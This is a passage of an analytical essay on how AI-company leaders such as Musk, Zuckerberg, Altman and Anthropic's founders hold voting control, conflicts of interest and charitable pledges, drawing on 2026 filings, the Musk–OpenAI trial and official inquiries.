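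The arrangement at Tesla keeps a check on Musk, though a weaker one than "I can be fired" suggests. He may have accepted this limit only because he could not get more control. At his other big company, where he could have super-voting shares, he chose to have them.

### SpaceX

SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, also became an AI company in February 2026, when it acquired xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. It went public that June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two classes of shares. Class A shares, which the public can buy, have one vote each, while Class B shares, nearly all of which belong to Musk, have ten.

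According to the filing, Musk would have 82.3% of the votes if the banks selling the shares used their option to buy extra ones. SpaceX (2026) announced that they did. He owns about 46% of the company by the filing's share counts, or about 40% excluding shares he has yet to earn. At the planned offering price of $135, that 40% was worth about $640 billion.

| | Tesla, if Musk earns the full 2025 award | SpaceX, after its listing |
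|---|---|---|
| His share of the company | About 25% | About 46%, including unearned shares |
| His share of the votes | About 25% | 82.3% |
| Who can dismiss him | The board | Holders of most Class B shares, which means Musk himself |

Under SpaceX's charter, only a majority of the Class B shares can remove Musk from the board or from his leadership posts, and he holds about 92% of them. In a letter reported by Fortune (2026), a group of fund overseers pointed out that "as a mathematical matter" he can lose his job only by voting against himself. Eight months before he took SpaceX public on these terms, Musk told Tesla's investors that he wanted it to remain possible to fire him if he went insane.

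SpaceX also gave Musk votes on shares that bring him no money for now. In January 2026 its board granted him a billion Class B shares, which he will earn only if the company reaches certain market values and establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. Another 302 million depend on market value and on building enormous data centres away from Earth. Musk may never earn any of these shares, but he can already vote them all, and they carry about a fifth of the company's votes. He would have controlled the company without them, with more than three-quarters of the votes.

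The grants are the best evidence for Musk's claim that he cares more about votes than money, because most people wouldn't much value shares that depend on a city on Mars. But they don't show that he wants only a moderate amount of influence.

Musk's salary at SpaceX is $54,080, less than the $65,638 OpenAI paid Altman in 2024. A small salary is very weak evidence of what a leader stands to gain or how much he controls.

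### Who supervises him

Because Musk has most of the votes, SpaceX can opt out of some stock exchange rules, including the requirement that only independent directors serve on the pay committee. SpaceX said it would use this exemption. The committee includes Antonio Gracias, whose investment firm leases computing equipment to xAI under three contracts worth about $20.2 billion in total. Its chair, Ira Ehrenpreis, is one of the two Tesla directors whom Glass Lewis had opposed.

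Musk also has outside holdings that do business with SpaceX. According to SpaceX, xAI bought $506 million of goods and services in 2025 from Tesla, of which Musk owns about 20%. He gains on both sides of such a deal, but not equally, so the price affects how much he gains.

SpaceX has some safeguards. It counts five of its eight directors as independent, and its audit committee reviews deals with insiders, excluding any member with an interest in the deal. But the Class B shareholders elect five of the directors, so Musk chooses a majority of the board, and he has enough votes to elect the other three as well. Fortune reports that shareholders who think he has treated them unfairly have to take their claims to arbitration instead of court.

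### Does control protect against bad decisions?

Musk's argument at Tesla deserves a serious answer. Outside shareholders may know little about robots or AI, and most of them want a good return. If a company controls millions of capable robots, it matters a great deal who can take it over through a shareholder vote. A founder with secure control can refuse to release a dangerous product even when investors demand it. OpenAI's 2019 structure relied on similar reasoning but gave control to a nonprofit board.

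Some evidence also suggests that founder control does not harm investors. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter's finding that technology companies with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The gap may be partly because founders of the most promising companies have the bargaining power to insist on extra votes. But share prices are a poor guide to whether a company is handling a dangerous technology safely.

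The argument would justify giving control to any leader who trusts his own judgement, because it assumes that the danger comes from other people. If a robot army is too dangerous to leave to whoever wins a shareholder vote, it is also dangerous in the hands of one man. Shareholders can replace a bad board, but not a controlling owner who changes for the worse. Musk's co-founders at OpenAI made much the same objection when he asked for control there in 2017.

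Even if Musk sincerely doesn't want the money and never spends a dollar of the Tesla award, he still asked for it because of the power it would give him. He is therefore a clear counterexample to the inference that someone who doesn't want money doesn't want power.

### Zuckerberg's 99%

Mark Zuckerberg had separated wealth from votes differently ten years earlier. In December 2015, he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised in a published letter to their newborn daughter to give away 99% of their Facebook shares, then worth about $45 billion, during their lives. At the same time, Facebook, now Meta, told investors that Zuckerberg intended to keep a majority of the votes for the foreseeable future. He was open about both intentions and did not present the gift as a reason to trust him with the company.

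Meta's shares work much like those of SpaceX. Zuckerberg's Class B shares have ten votes each and normally become ordinary one-vote shares when he sells them. If a founder owns a fraction *s* of a company in ten-vote shares, and everyone else has one-vote shares, the founder's share of the votes is 10*s* / (1 + 9*s*):

| Founder's share of the company | Founder's share of the votes |
|---|---|
| 20% | 71% |
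| 13% | 60% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 1% | 9% |

A founder keeps a majority of the votes until his stake falls to one-eleventh of the company, or about 9.1%. Zuckerberg has owned roughly 13% of Meta in recent years and held about 60% of the votes. He could sell about 30% of his shares, give the proceeds to charity and still outvote everyone else combined.

Zuckerberg could not sell 99% of his Meta shares and keep control of the company, because he would be left with 0.13% of Meta and little more than 1% of the votes. If he fully carries out his promise to give those shares away, he will eventually lose control, unless they go to an organisation whose votes he directs. But he made the promise at 31 and has his whole life to fulfil it, so he can put off that loss for decades. He and his wife, Priscilla Chan, also chose to give through the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a company they control,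 instead of an independent charity. Zuckerberg kept the votes attached to the shares he moved into it.

In 2016 Facebook proposed issuing new shares with no votes so that Zuckerberg could give away stock without losing control. He could have given away the new shares and kept his Class B shares. Some shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in September 2017, shortly before the trial. Zuckerberg said the share price had risen so much that he could pay for his philanthropy and keep control for 20 years or more without the new shares.

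Zuckerberg's promise is a much larger financial sacrifice than most rich people ever make, and giving the money away may do a great deal of good. But it has not made him any easier to fire. Altman cited two limits on his own power in 2023, and neither applies to Zuckerberg, who has super-voting shares and can replace any board that tries to fire him.

Founders with ten-vote shares must still own a reasonable part of the company to control it. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic's founders have reduced that requirement further with a single controlling share, which would let them keep their say even after giving away 98% of their stock.

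## April to June 2026: what the Musk trial and official inquiries disclosed

Musk made another claim of financial disinterest at the trial of his lawsuit against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, with Microsoft as a co-defendant, which began before a jury in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. He had filed the suit in August 2024. Musk alleged that Altman and Brockman had taken his donations for a charity and then turned it into a business that made them rich. His legal claims were breach of charitable trust (using charitable assets for some other purpose) and unjust enrichment (keeping a gain that one has no right to).

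Musk wanted the defendants to give up as much as $150 billion, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He also asked the court to undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company and to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. The money would have gone to an OpenAI nonprofit, as DW reported, so Musk would have received none of it.

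### What Musk stood to gain

Musk could have gained a great deal from winning even if he received no damages. He owns about 40% of SpaceX, which by then included OpenAI's competitor xAI and was about to go public. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, told the jury that the company has never made a profit. Any large part of $150 billion, more than a sixth of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, would have been very hard for it to pay. Losing its two leaders and its corporate structure at the same time would have set it back further.

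Musk had also tried to buy OpenAI while he was suing it, making an unsolicited offer of $97 billion for control in 2025. Taylor testified that a bid for the nonprofit by "a group of for-profit investors" had "felt contradictory to the spirit of this lawsuit", according to Field and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for the technology site The Verge. The nonprofit's board rejected the offer because it did not think one person should control the mission. Taylor was a witness for the other side, but his point is a good one, because Musk was asking a court to protect a charity from investors even though he had led a group of investors trying to acquire it.

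OpenAI says it offered Musk equity several times and he declined. Even 1% of the company would now be worth more than $8 billion. Altman testified that Musk didn't invest because he had decided to stop investing in start-ups he did not control. If that is true, Musk gave up a fortune because he could not also control the company.

### The Senate answer in front of a jury

Altman took the stand on 12 May. Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, began his cross-examination by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman said he believed so. When Molo asked whether he always told the truth, Altman replied that there had surely been times in his life when he had not.

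Molo then listed former colleagues who had testified under oath that Altman lied to or misled them: Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. The day before, Sutskever had confirmed writing a memo to the board in 2023 that described a "consistent pattern of lying" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Altman said he disagreed with these assessments.

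Molo also challenged what Altman told the Senate in 2023. He suggested that Altman had claimed to have no equity in OpenAI without disclosing an indirect interest through another company, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Altman confirmed that he holds an indirect interest through Y Combinator, Bloomberg reported. After Molo named several people and government bodies that he believed Altman had lied to, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers reminded the jury that "lawyers' questions are not evidence", according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). Altman's lawyers later complained in a brief of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", Tech Brew reported.

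Some of the coverage wrongly treated Altman's Y Combinator interest as a revelation. In iwirednews' *Memes on his phone! Sam Altmans trial testimony takes a turn* (2026), he admits to it "for the first time ever", but he had mentioned it at a conference in June 2023, and OpenAI's website acknowledged it by December 2024. According to Rude Vulture, a witness testified that it had been on the website "for as long as I can remember", but could not recall when the board first learned of it. What was new on 12 May was that a lawyer confronted Altman with both statements in front of a jury.

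### Was the answer false?

Altman's statement "I have no equity in OpenAI" would be false if equity included indirect interests, but hardly anybody uses the word that way. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, so everyone whose pension fund owns Microsoft shares would also have equity in OpenAI. Altman had more responsibility to mention his indirect stake than a pension saver would, because he used to run Y Combinator and knew about its investment, but he still did not own the shares himself.

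Altman's answer was true but incomplete if "equity" means shares in one's own name, which is the reading that best fits the known facts. How much the omission matters depends on what the listener wanted to know. Kennedy had just asked whether Altman made a lot of money, so he probably took "no equity" to mean that Altman would not get much richer if OpenAI did well. In that everyday sense, the answer was accurate only if the stake was small.

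Nobody has published a figure for Altman's share of Y Combinator's stake. Gruber, whom Willison (2026) quotes, estimates that the whole stake is worth more than $5 billion at the 2026 valuation. A 1% share would be worth about $51 million, or a little over 1% of Altman's fortune, which Forbes estimates at $4 billion. His share would have to be about 8% to make up a tenth of his fortune.

In 2023 the stake was worth far less, because OpenAI's valuation was roughly a thirtieth of what it is now. Unless Altman had an unusually large part of the fund, he was not misleading Kennedy about how much he stood to gain from OpenAI's shares. But Kennedy would have had much more reason to be surprised by another document that Molo showed the jury, a list of Altman's investments in companies that do business with OpenAI.

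### Altman's stakes in OpenAI's business partners

The list covers nine companies and gives the value of his holdings on 31 December 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reported the main figures:

| Company | Business | Altman's stake | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy | Nuclear fusion | $1.7 billion | 2024 agreement on future energy; another in March 2026 |
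| Stripe | Financial software | $633 million | Has a deal with OpenAI |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing drugs | $258 million | Has a deal with OpenAI |
| Cerebras | Computer chips | $3.2 million | $10 billion computing deal |
| Reddit | Social media | Sold by the end of 2025 | $200 million data deal in 2024 |

The other four companies are Lattice (staff management software), Humane (AI devices), Software Applications (AI software) and Formation Bio (drug development using AI). OpenAI has bought some of the companies on the list, according to iwirednews.

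Altman has almost no financial interest in OpenAI itself, but his three largest stakes in companies that deal with it add up to about $2.6 billion, well over half of Forbes's estimate of his fortune.

The total exaggerates the conflict in one way, because many of these companies would be valuable whatever OpenAI did. Stripe, for example, has so many customers that one more contract is unlikely to change its value much. Altman also invested in some of the companies long before they did business with OpenAI. He first invested in Helion in 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit lab. When a prolific start-up investor runs a large technology company, some of his investments will probably overlap with its business.

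However, Altman's lack of OpenAI shares makes these conflicts worse, because a chief executive who owns no shares in a company bears none of the shareholders' loss when it overpays a firm he has invested in. Suppose Ana runs an invented company, Larkspur, and owns half of the firm that rents it computers. If she lets Larkspur overpay that firm by $100,000, she gains $50,000. Owning 60% of Larkspur would also lose her $60,000, leaving her $10,000 poorer and giving her a reason to object to the price. If she owns none of Larkspur, she keeps the full $50,000.

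This makes "I have no equity" poor reassurance about a deal between OpenAI and a company Altman partly owns, but it does not mean that he ever made OpenAI overpay. OpenAI told Fortune in 2023 that he spent little time investing, but that is not much reassurance either, because a stake can influence its owner's decisions even if he spends no time on it.

### Helion, step by step

Altman confirmed at the trial that he owns about a third of Helion, a company based in Washington state that is trying to build the world's first fusion power plant. He has been its chairman since 2015 and has invested $375 million in it. No company has yet shown that fusion, the process that powers the sun, can produce electricity commercially.

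Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. The two companies signed their first agreement in 2024. Altman said that OpenAI has never bought or received any power from Helion, and that the agreement gave it a chance to do so later, according to GeekWire. He said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign the agreement.

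In March 2026, he left Helion's board as the two companies considered a larger deal. He told the court he knew of a second agreement that month but not its details.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion at a valuation of about $35 billion, up from $5.4 billion previously. The House Oversight Committee (2026) repeated this in a letter to him. Investors usually value a private company by multiplying the share price in its latest funding round by the total number of shares. OpenAI would have bought less than 2% of Helion, but the price it paid would have raised the stated value of everyone else's shares more than sixfold.

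At that price, Altman's $1.7 billion stake would have been worth about $11 billion. His paper gain of about $9 billion would have been nearly as much as the $10.5 billion that a 7% stake in OpenAI would have been worth in 2024, and he could still have said that he owned no OpenAI shares.

Altman's gain is only on paper. Helion has no revenue, and he might never find buyers for a third of the company at that price. He may also be right about fusion. AI data centres use enormous amounts of electricity, OpenAI needs more of it, and Altman risked his own money on Helion years before that need arose. Still, some OpenAI employees were reportedly "unnerved" by the proposal and stayed out of an internal chat channel about it because they feared their comments might end up in court.

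### What recusal can and can't prevent

Altman told the jury that his recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". These are the most important parts of a deal to stay out of, because recusal meant that he could not approve a bad price for his own benefit and that someone else at OpenAI could reject the deal. If the directors who decided had no stake in Helion and knew about his, the procedure worked as intended. Altman said that his conflicts were fully disclosed.

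Recusal of this kind does not cover what happens before the decision. Altman raised the idea of working with Helion and recommended it. The model policy for nonprofit hospitals by Brauer and Kaiser would have allowed that, since it lets an interested person make a presentation before leaving the room. But the chief executive's recommendation to the board gives a supplier a considerable advantage. Employees who then assess the deal know that their boss favors it and will gain from it, and he remains their boss throughout.

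Altman also stays involved in decisions that affect Helion indirectly. He told the court that securing energy and computing power takes up "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI, and he did this work while chairing Helion's board. Recusing himself from one contract would not have prevented him from improving Helion's prospects by turning down another power company or persuading colleagues that OpenAI would soon need far more electricity. Nobody has shown that he did either.

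As a director of both OpenAI and Helion, Altman owed loyalty to both the buyer and the seller in any deal between them. Since leaving Helion's board, he owes it only to OpenAI, but he still owns about a third of Helion, so he gains as much from a deal as he did before. He could remove this financial conflict by selling the stake or giving it away.

### Reddit and Cerebras

Altman was much more involved in the Reddit deal. In May 2024, OpenAI agreed to a partnership that gave it access to Reddit's content. Reddit had gone public earlier that year, and on its first day of trading Altman's holdings were worth more than $600 million. Molo said Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations.

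Altman replied that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the background best. The board was to approve any final terms, and other people were in the room with him. "This was a well-discussed standard corporate recusal," he said.

He helped negotiate the deal, so this was not a recusal in the usual sense. By his account, the board knew about his conflict, let him negotiate anyway and kept the final say. Delaware law can protect a deal that informed, disinterested directors approve, so the arrangement may have been legal. The board may also have been right that nobody else could do the job as well. But the directors were relying on a negotiator who would benefit personally if OpenAI paid Reddit more.

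The $10 billion computing deal with the chip maker Cerebras has attracted attention because of its size, but Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth only $3.2 million at the end of 2025. Even if the deal had doubled the value of Cerebras, he would have gained less than a tenth of 1% of his fortune, so it is hard to believe that this affected his judgement.

The *Journal* also reported that in the summer of 2025 Altman approached Stoke Space, a rocket maker backed by his family office, about working with OpenAI on data centres in space. Stoke was not among the nine companies that Reuters named from the court document. A list of existing business partners omits companies that have only held talks with OpenAI, so it can't show the full extent of his conflicts.

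### Brockman's stake

Brockman owns about 3.5% of OpenAI, a stake he valued in court at almost $30 billion. That is more than seven times Altman's entire fortune, so Brockman has gained far more from OpenAI than Altman has.

The trial also revealed financial ties between Altman and Brockman. According to the House Oversight Committee, Brockman owns stakes in two start-ups that Altman has backed, as well as a percentage of Altman's family fund. If Altman recuses himself from a decision about one of his investments but Brockman takes part, the conflict of interest may remain. The letter does not name the two start-ups, so it is unclear which decisions this would affect.

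Altman said at the trial that he was the only member of OpenAI's executive team without equity in the company. He said this was why he had legally controlled the OpenAI Startup Fund, a large investment fund, since putting anyone else in charge would have had "adverse tax consequences". He also said he never received any money from the fund.

OpenAI's ownership also suggests that people who forgo shares may still want power. In the company's early years, Altman and Musk competed to be its chief executive. Neither has direct equity in it today, while Brockman, who did not compete for the post, has a stake worth almost $30 billion. Their shareholdings would have been a misleading guide to which of them wanted to be in charge, though three people are far too few to establish a pattern, and each had his own reasons for holding shares or not.

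### Altman on running things

Some of Altman's testimony related more directly to his wish for power. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever had emailed him to ask how AGI connected to his "political goals". Molo asked which goals they meant, and Altman said he had been thinking of running for governor of California.

People who consider running for governor of California, one of the most powerful elected offices in the United States, usually want to exercise authority over others, though they may want it for good reasons. Altman never ran, but because the job's main attraction is power, his answer is more informative about his ambitions in 2017 than anything he has said about shares.

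He also told the jury that after the board fired him in November 2023, Microsoft would have offered him "a ton of money" and an easier life, but that he returned to OpenAI because he cared about the mission and the people. This is another claim of financial disinterest, and it may well be sincere. But he would have worked under another chief executive at Microsoft, while at OpenAI he was the chief executive himself, so a wish to be in charge could also explain his return.

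According to The Mendocino Voice, one of his conditions for returning was that the old board be replaced by one that was "stable" and "would work with me". Most executives would say much the same after such a week, and a company can't function if its board and chief executive are in open conflict. Still, he was setting terms for the people who would supervise him, and by then he had enough support to get most of what he asked for.

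Molo pointed out that OpenAI's board chooses the chief executive and that Altman sits on it. "Do you think you'd ever fire yourself?" he asked. "I have no current plans to do so," Altman said. The question was a poor test of Altman's power, because the foundation's other seven directors are independent and could outvote him. A better question would have been whether they could make a dismissal last, which their predecessors failed to do.

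### The verdict

Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) presented the case as a test of whether either man could be trusted to put AI safety ahead of money and control. The jury decided on 18 May, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. It did not rule on whether either man could be trusted.

The time limit for suing in this case was two to three years. Musk sued in August 2024, so the cutoff for his claims was August 2022 or August 2021. OpenAI had announced its for-profit arm in March 2019 and had sent Musk its plans in advance. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had supported the idea of a for-profit subsidiary and acted only when he saw OpenAI succeed as a competitor to xAI.

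The jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late. It did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity or enriched themselves unfairly, or whether Altman had misled the Senate. The verdict therefore doesn't show that Altman's account of his finances was complete, or support Musk's description of him as a thief.

Musk's lawsuit still gave the public much better information about Altman's finances. Outsiders had previously depended on press reports, scattered filings and OpenAI's assurances. The trial produced a dated list with values, and Altman had to explain under oath what he meant by recusal.

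### Congress and the attorneys general

Two sets of officials took up the same questions during the trial. On 8 May, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman that the committee was investigating whether people use nonprofits' money to "artificially inflate valuations" of companies in which an executive has an interest. The proposed Helion investment would be an example if the price was more than the company was worth. A high valuation alone would not prove that, because other investors might have been willing to pay as much.

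According to the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI's new board had set up an audit committee to review conflicts involving directors and officers, including Altman. Comer asked for a briefing on the committee and for all documents since 2015 about it and about OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies. The deadline was 22 May.

The letter is weak evidence against Altman because its allegations come from news reports. One allegation is that the old board asked him to step down partly because it knew too little about his investments to tell how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals. The published summary of WilmerHale's review attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust and did not mention his investments. Both accounts could be right, since being unable to find out what Altman owned could have given the directors a reason to stop trusting him.

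Comer's requests were well aimed, however, because audit committee records could show whether Altman disclosed his stake in Helion before recommending the company, who negotiated the price and whether the directors ever refused him anything. The trial left those questions largely unanswered because the jury heard about Altman's recusals mainly from Altman himself.

On 12 May, the day Altman testified, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine OpenAI's documents closely before the company sold shares to the public. They wrote that Altman's conduct "raises serious legal questions and demands close scrutiny". The states were Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Montana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and West Virginia. The SEC declined to comment.

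All these officials belong to one party, and they acted during the last weeks of a trial in which Musk's lawyers were attacking Altman's honesty, so a sceptic might suspect political motives. Whatever the officials' motives, people who buy OpenAI's shares will have good reason to ask whether its chief executive gains from the company's contracts.

The SEC is better placed than Congress to get an answer, because OpenAI can't go public without filing an S-1. SpaceX's S-1 disclosed xAI's purchases from Tesla and its leases with a director's investment firm, and OpenAI will have to report its significant dealings with companies in which Altman has a material interest. OpenAI submitted its filing confidentially in June 2026, a month after the trial. The public will not see it until shortly before the share sale, which Altman has postponed until 2027.

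## 2026: the Anthropic founders' giving pledge and their controlling share

OpenAI's S-1 is still confidential, but Anthropic published its own on 26 October 2026 and went public the next month. Altman says he owns no shares in OpenAI, while Anthropic's seven co-founders own many shares in their company and have promised to give away 80% of them. The listing gave the seven a majority of the votes on most shareholder matters, and they can keep that majority after making the donations.

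### From "our wealth" to "personal equity"

Dario Amodei announced the pledge in his January 2026 essay, in a passage about inequality. He was worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). He wrote that wealthy people have an obligation to help solve the problem, and that it saddened him that so many of them, especially in the technology industry, dismiss philanthropy as fraudulent or useless. According to NDTV, his counterexamples were the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the US government's programme against AIDS abroad, which he credited with saving tens of millions of lives. He added that Anthropic's staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars.

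In the essay, the co-founders pledged to give away "80% of our wealth", but in the S-1 they each pledged 80% of their "personal equity in Anthropic". The difference is probably small today, since most of their wealth is likely in Anthropic stock, but it could grow if they make money elsewhere.

In the S-1, Anthropic also describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and doesn't specify when the founders will give or to whom. They could use charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or other vehicles. A founder could wait for decades, give to a foundation they run, or change their mind. Anthropic had good reason to be candid, because investors can sue a company over misleading statements in an S-1.

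The record of similar promises is discouraging. Critics complain that most signers of the Giving Pledge, a campaign that asks billionaires to donate most of their wealth, have not yet followed through (Fortune, 2026). The campaign lets signers give in their wills, so those who haven't followed through may still do so, and outsiders may have to wait until a signer dies to find out whether the pledge was sincere.

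Many people call Benjamin Mann a co-founder of Anthropic, where he has worked since it began. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company said it is "still fair" to call him one. But the S-1 uses the word only for the other seven, so its statement about the pledge does not include him. He also has no part in the founders' controlling vote.

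### What one founder would give up

The seven founders each hold about 232 million to 244 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. Together they own about 1.69 billion shares, roughly a tenth of the company. In the last private funding round, in spring 2026, investors paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share. At that price the founders' shares were worth $99.3 billion, and 80% of them were worth $79.4 billion, nearly half the estimated assets of the OpenAI Foundation.

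The private price soon went out of date. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on 19 November, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*. Here is what the pledge would mean for a founder who starts with 240 million shares:

| | Shares | Value at $58.90 | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before giving anything | 240 million | $14.1 billion | $19.9 billion |
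| After giving away 80% | 48 million | $2.8 billion | $4.0 billion |
| The least that keeps a say in the controlling vote (2%) | 4.8 million | $283 million | $398 million |

This founder would give up more than $11 billion at the lower price if he kept the pledge, which few people have ever done. It would make little difference to how he lives, because he would still have more money than he could easily spend. He would also still hold ten times the number of shares he needs to help direct the founders' vote.

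How much charities receive depends heavily on when the founders give. Anthropic's shares first traded on the stock exchange at $111.50, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, and closed the next day at $88.91. Over that period, the value of the pledged shares fell from about $150 billion to $120 billion.

There is limited evidence of actual giving. Dario Amodei had moved 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds by 30 September 2026. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity whose donor gives up ownership of what he puts in but can recommend where the charity sends the money. The shares were worth about $380 million at the listing price, a little over 2% of what Amodei has promised. Lichtenberg adds that Amodei still votes the shares under agreements with the funds.

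The founders do not seem to have sold much of their stock either. The S-1 lists all seven as sellers in the offering, but existing shareholders together sold only about 24 million shares, equal to 1.4% of the founders' combined holding. The donations will now be easier for outsiders to follow, because US rules require directors and senior executives of listed companies to report gifts of their shares within two business days.

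### A share with votes and no money

Anthropic has five classes of stock. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls this "a novel capital and corporate governance structure". The amended version of 2 November did not change the founders' or the trust's shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Economic rights | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
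| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Only on "certain limited matters" |

The general vote covers matters put to shareholders as a body, including the election of three of the seven directors. Delaware also requires shareholder approval for most mergers and most changes to a company's charter, so the founders can block those by themselves. Issuing new shares does not dilute the Class F vote, because the Class A shares together hold 49.9% of the vote however many Anthropic sells.

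The founders can also vote their own Class A shares. About a third of the company's stock is non-voting Class N, so the founders' tenth of the company comes to around 14% of Class A, or 7% of the general vote. That brings their share of the vote to about 57%. If they donate 80% of their shares and the recipients vote independently, it will fall to between 51% and 52%.

Without Class F, the same donations would have cut the founders' share of the votes from around 14% to about 3%. Class F therefore lets them keep the pledge without losing control, whereas Zuckerberg may eventually lose control by keeping his promise.

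The founders did not have this control when they made the pledge. In August 2026 The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the new stock would be the first to give Anthropic's leaders extra voting power. The company asked its shareholders to approve the plan in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

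### How the seven share one vote

No founder controls the Class F share alone. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that a majority of the seven members decides how to vote it, so any four can direct 50.1% of the vote over the other three's objections.

The founders control the outcome of a vote only when most of them agree. Otherwise, the Class F votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. If Class A holders voted 60% to 40% for a merger while the founders were deadlocked, the Class F votes would also split 60 to 40, and the merger would pass.

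A founder remains a member by keeping at least 2% of the Class A shares they held at the listing. The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three members. This prevents a single remaining founder from running the company through that share, but control could still become very concentrated. If only three members were left, two of them would form a majority. At the 2% minimum, those two would together own about 9.6 million shares, around 0.05% of Anthropic, and would direct 50.1% of the general vote.

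This still gives Amodei less control than Musk has at SpaceX. Amodei needs at least three of the other six founders to agree with him, and one of the six is his sister Daniela, the company's president and board chair.

### The trust's four directors

The main limit on the founders is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to help keep the company to its public purpose. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors through its single Class T share, although one of those seats needs additional approval. Amodei could therefore lose his job even if all seven founders wanted him to keep it.

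The trustees are supposed to be financially disinterested, as most of OpenAI's directors were in 2023. They serve renewable one-year terms and choose their successors by majority vote. The founders can't use their Class F share to vote them out, because it carries no vote on trustees or the trust's directors. Under the Delaware definition, Anthropic appears to have two controlling stockholders: the founders' company, with most of the votes, and the trust, with most of the board, though neither has any right to the profits.

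The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston notes that Anthropic announced only in April 2026 that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board. By October they had lost that majority. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the forum user loops (2026) counted three trust appointees, three other directors and one empty trust seat, and found that the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie. Amodei's side could therefore have won a three-to-three vote while that seat was empty. The trust has a majority only when the trustees fill their seats.

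The listing also ended outside investors' right to elect their own director. Under the old charter, common shareholders elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares elected a third. The general vote now fills all three seats, and the founders hold most of that vote. The founders therefore gained control of the investors' seat, while the trust kept its four.

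A right to dismiss the chief executive may also be hard to use, as OpenAI's directors found in November 2023. Anthropic's trustees would face some of the same difficulties, because the company depends on its researchers and on Amazon and Google, which supply much of its computing power and together own 28% of its stock. Those shares carry no votes, but the two companies could still have influence, as Microsoft did at OpenAI without a vote.

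### Can the founders overrule the trust?

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that "with the employees they can overrule" the trust. If so, the trustees can restrain the founders only while enough employees take the trustees' side.

The first page of the S-1 supports part of this. Class F shares vote in the election of directors "other than the Class T directors", so the founders alone can't replace the trust's appointees. The trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove them, which leaves room for exceptions. Employees' Class E shares vote on "certain limited matters", which that page does not list. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes these matters as "specified protections". This wording neither confirms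 nor rules out that founders and employees together can override the trust.

The trust's history makes an override more plausible. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by people who helped design the trust, describes a supermajority of stockholders as a check on the trustees. The size of that supermajority was to increase as the technology became more powerful and the trust gained experience. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the arrangement.

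That power does not seem to have been in the company's charter. In the version in force before the listing, loops found no way for shareholders to override the trust, and converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. He inferred that the power must be in the trust's separate agreement, which was not public.

Mowshowitz is therefore probably right that some override exists, but how much it matters depends on how many employees would have to agree. Requiring only a bare majority of the staff would leave the trust exposed whenever the founders were popular, while requiring nine-tenths would protect it against almost anything short of a company-wide revolt. Requiring employees' consent also helps the trust by stopping the founders from acting alone, so the votes could threaten or protect the trustees depending on what the staff think.

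OpenAI's employees helped bring Altman back in 2023 without any such votes. Anthropic's staff might be more willing to oppose their founders over safety, but they too own stock, and the founders run the company.

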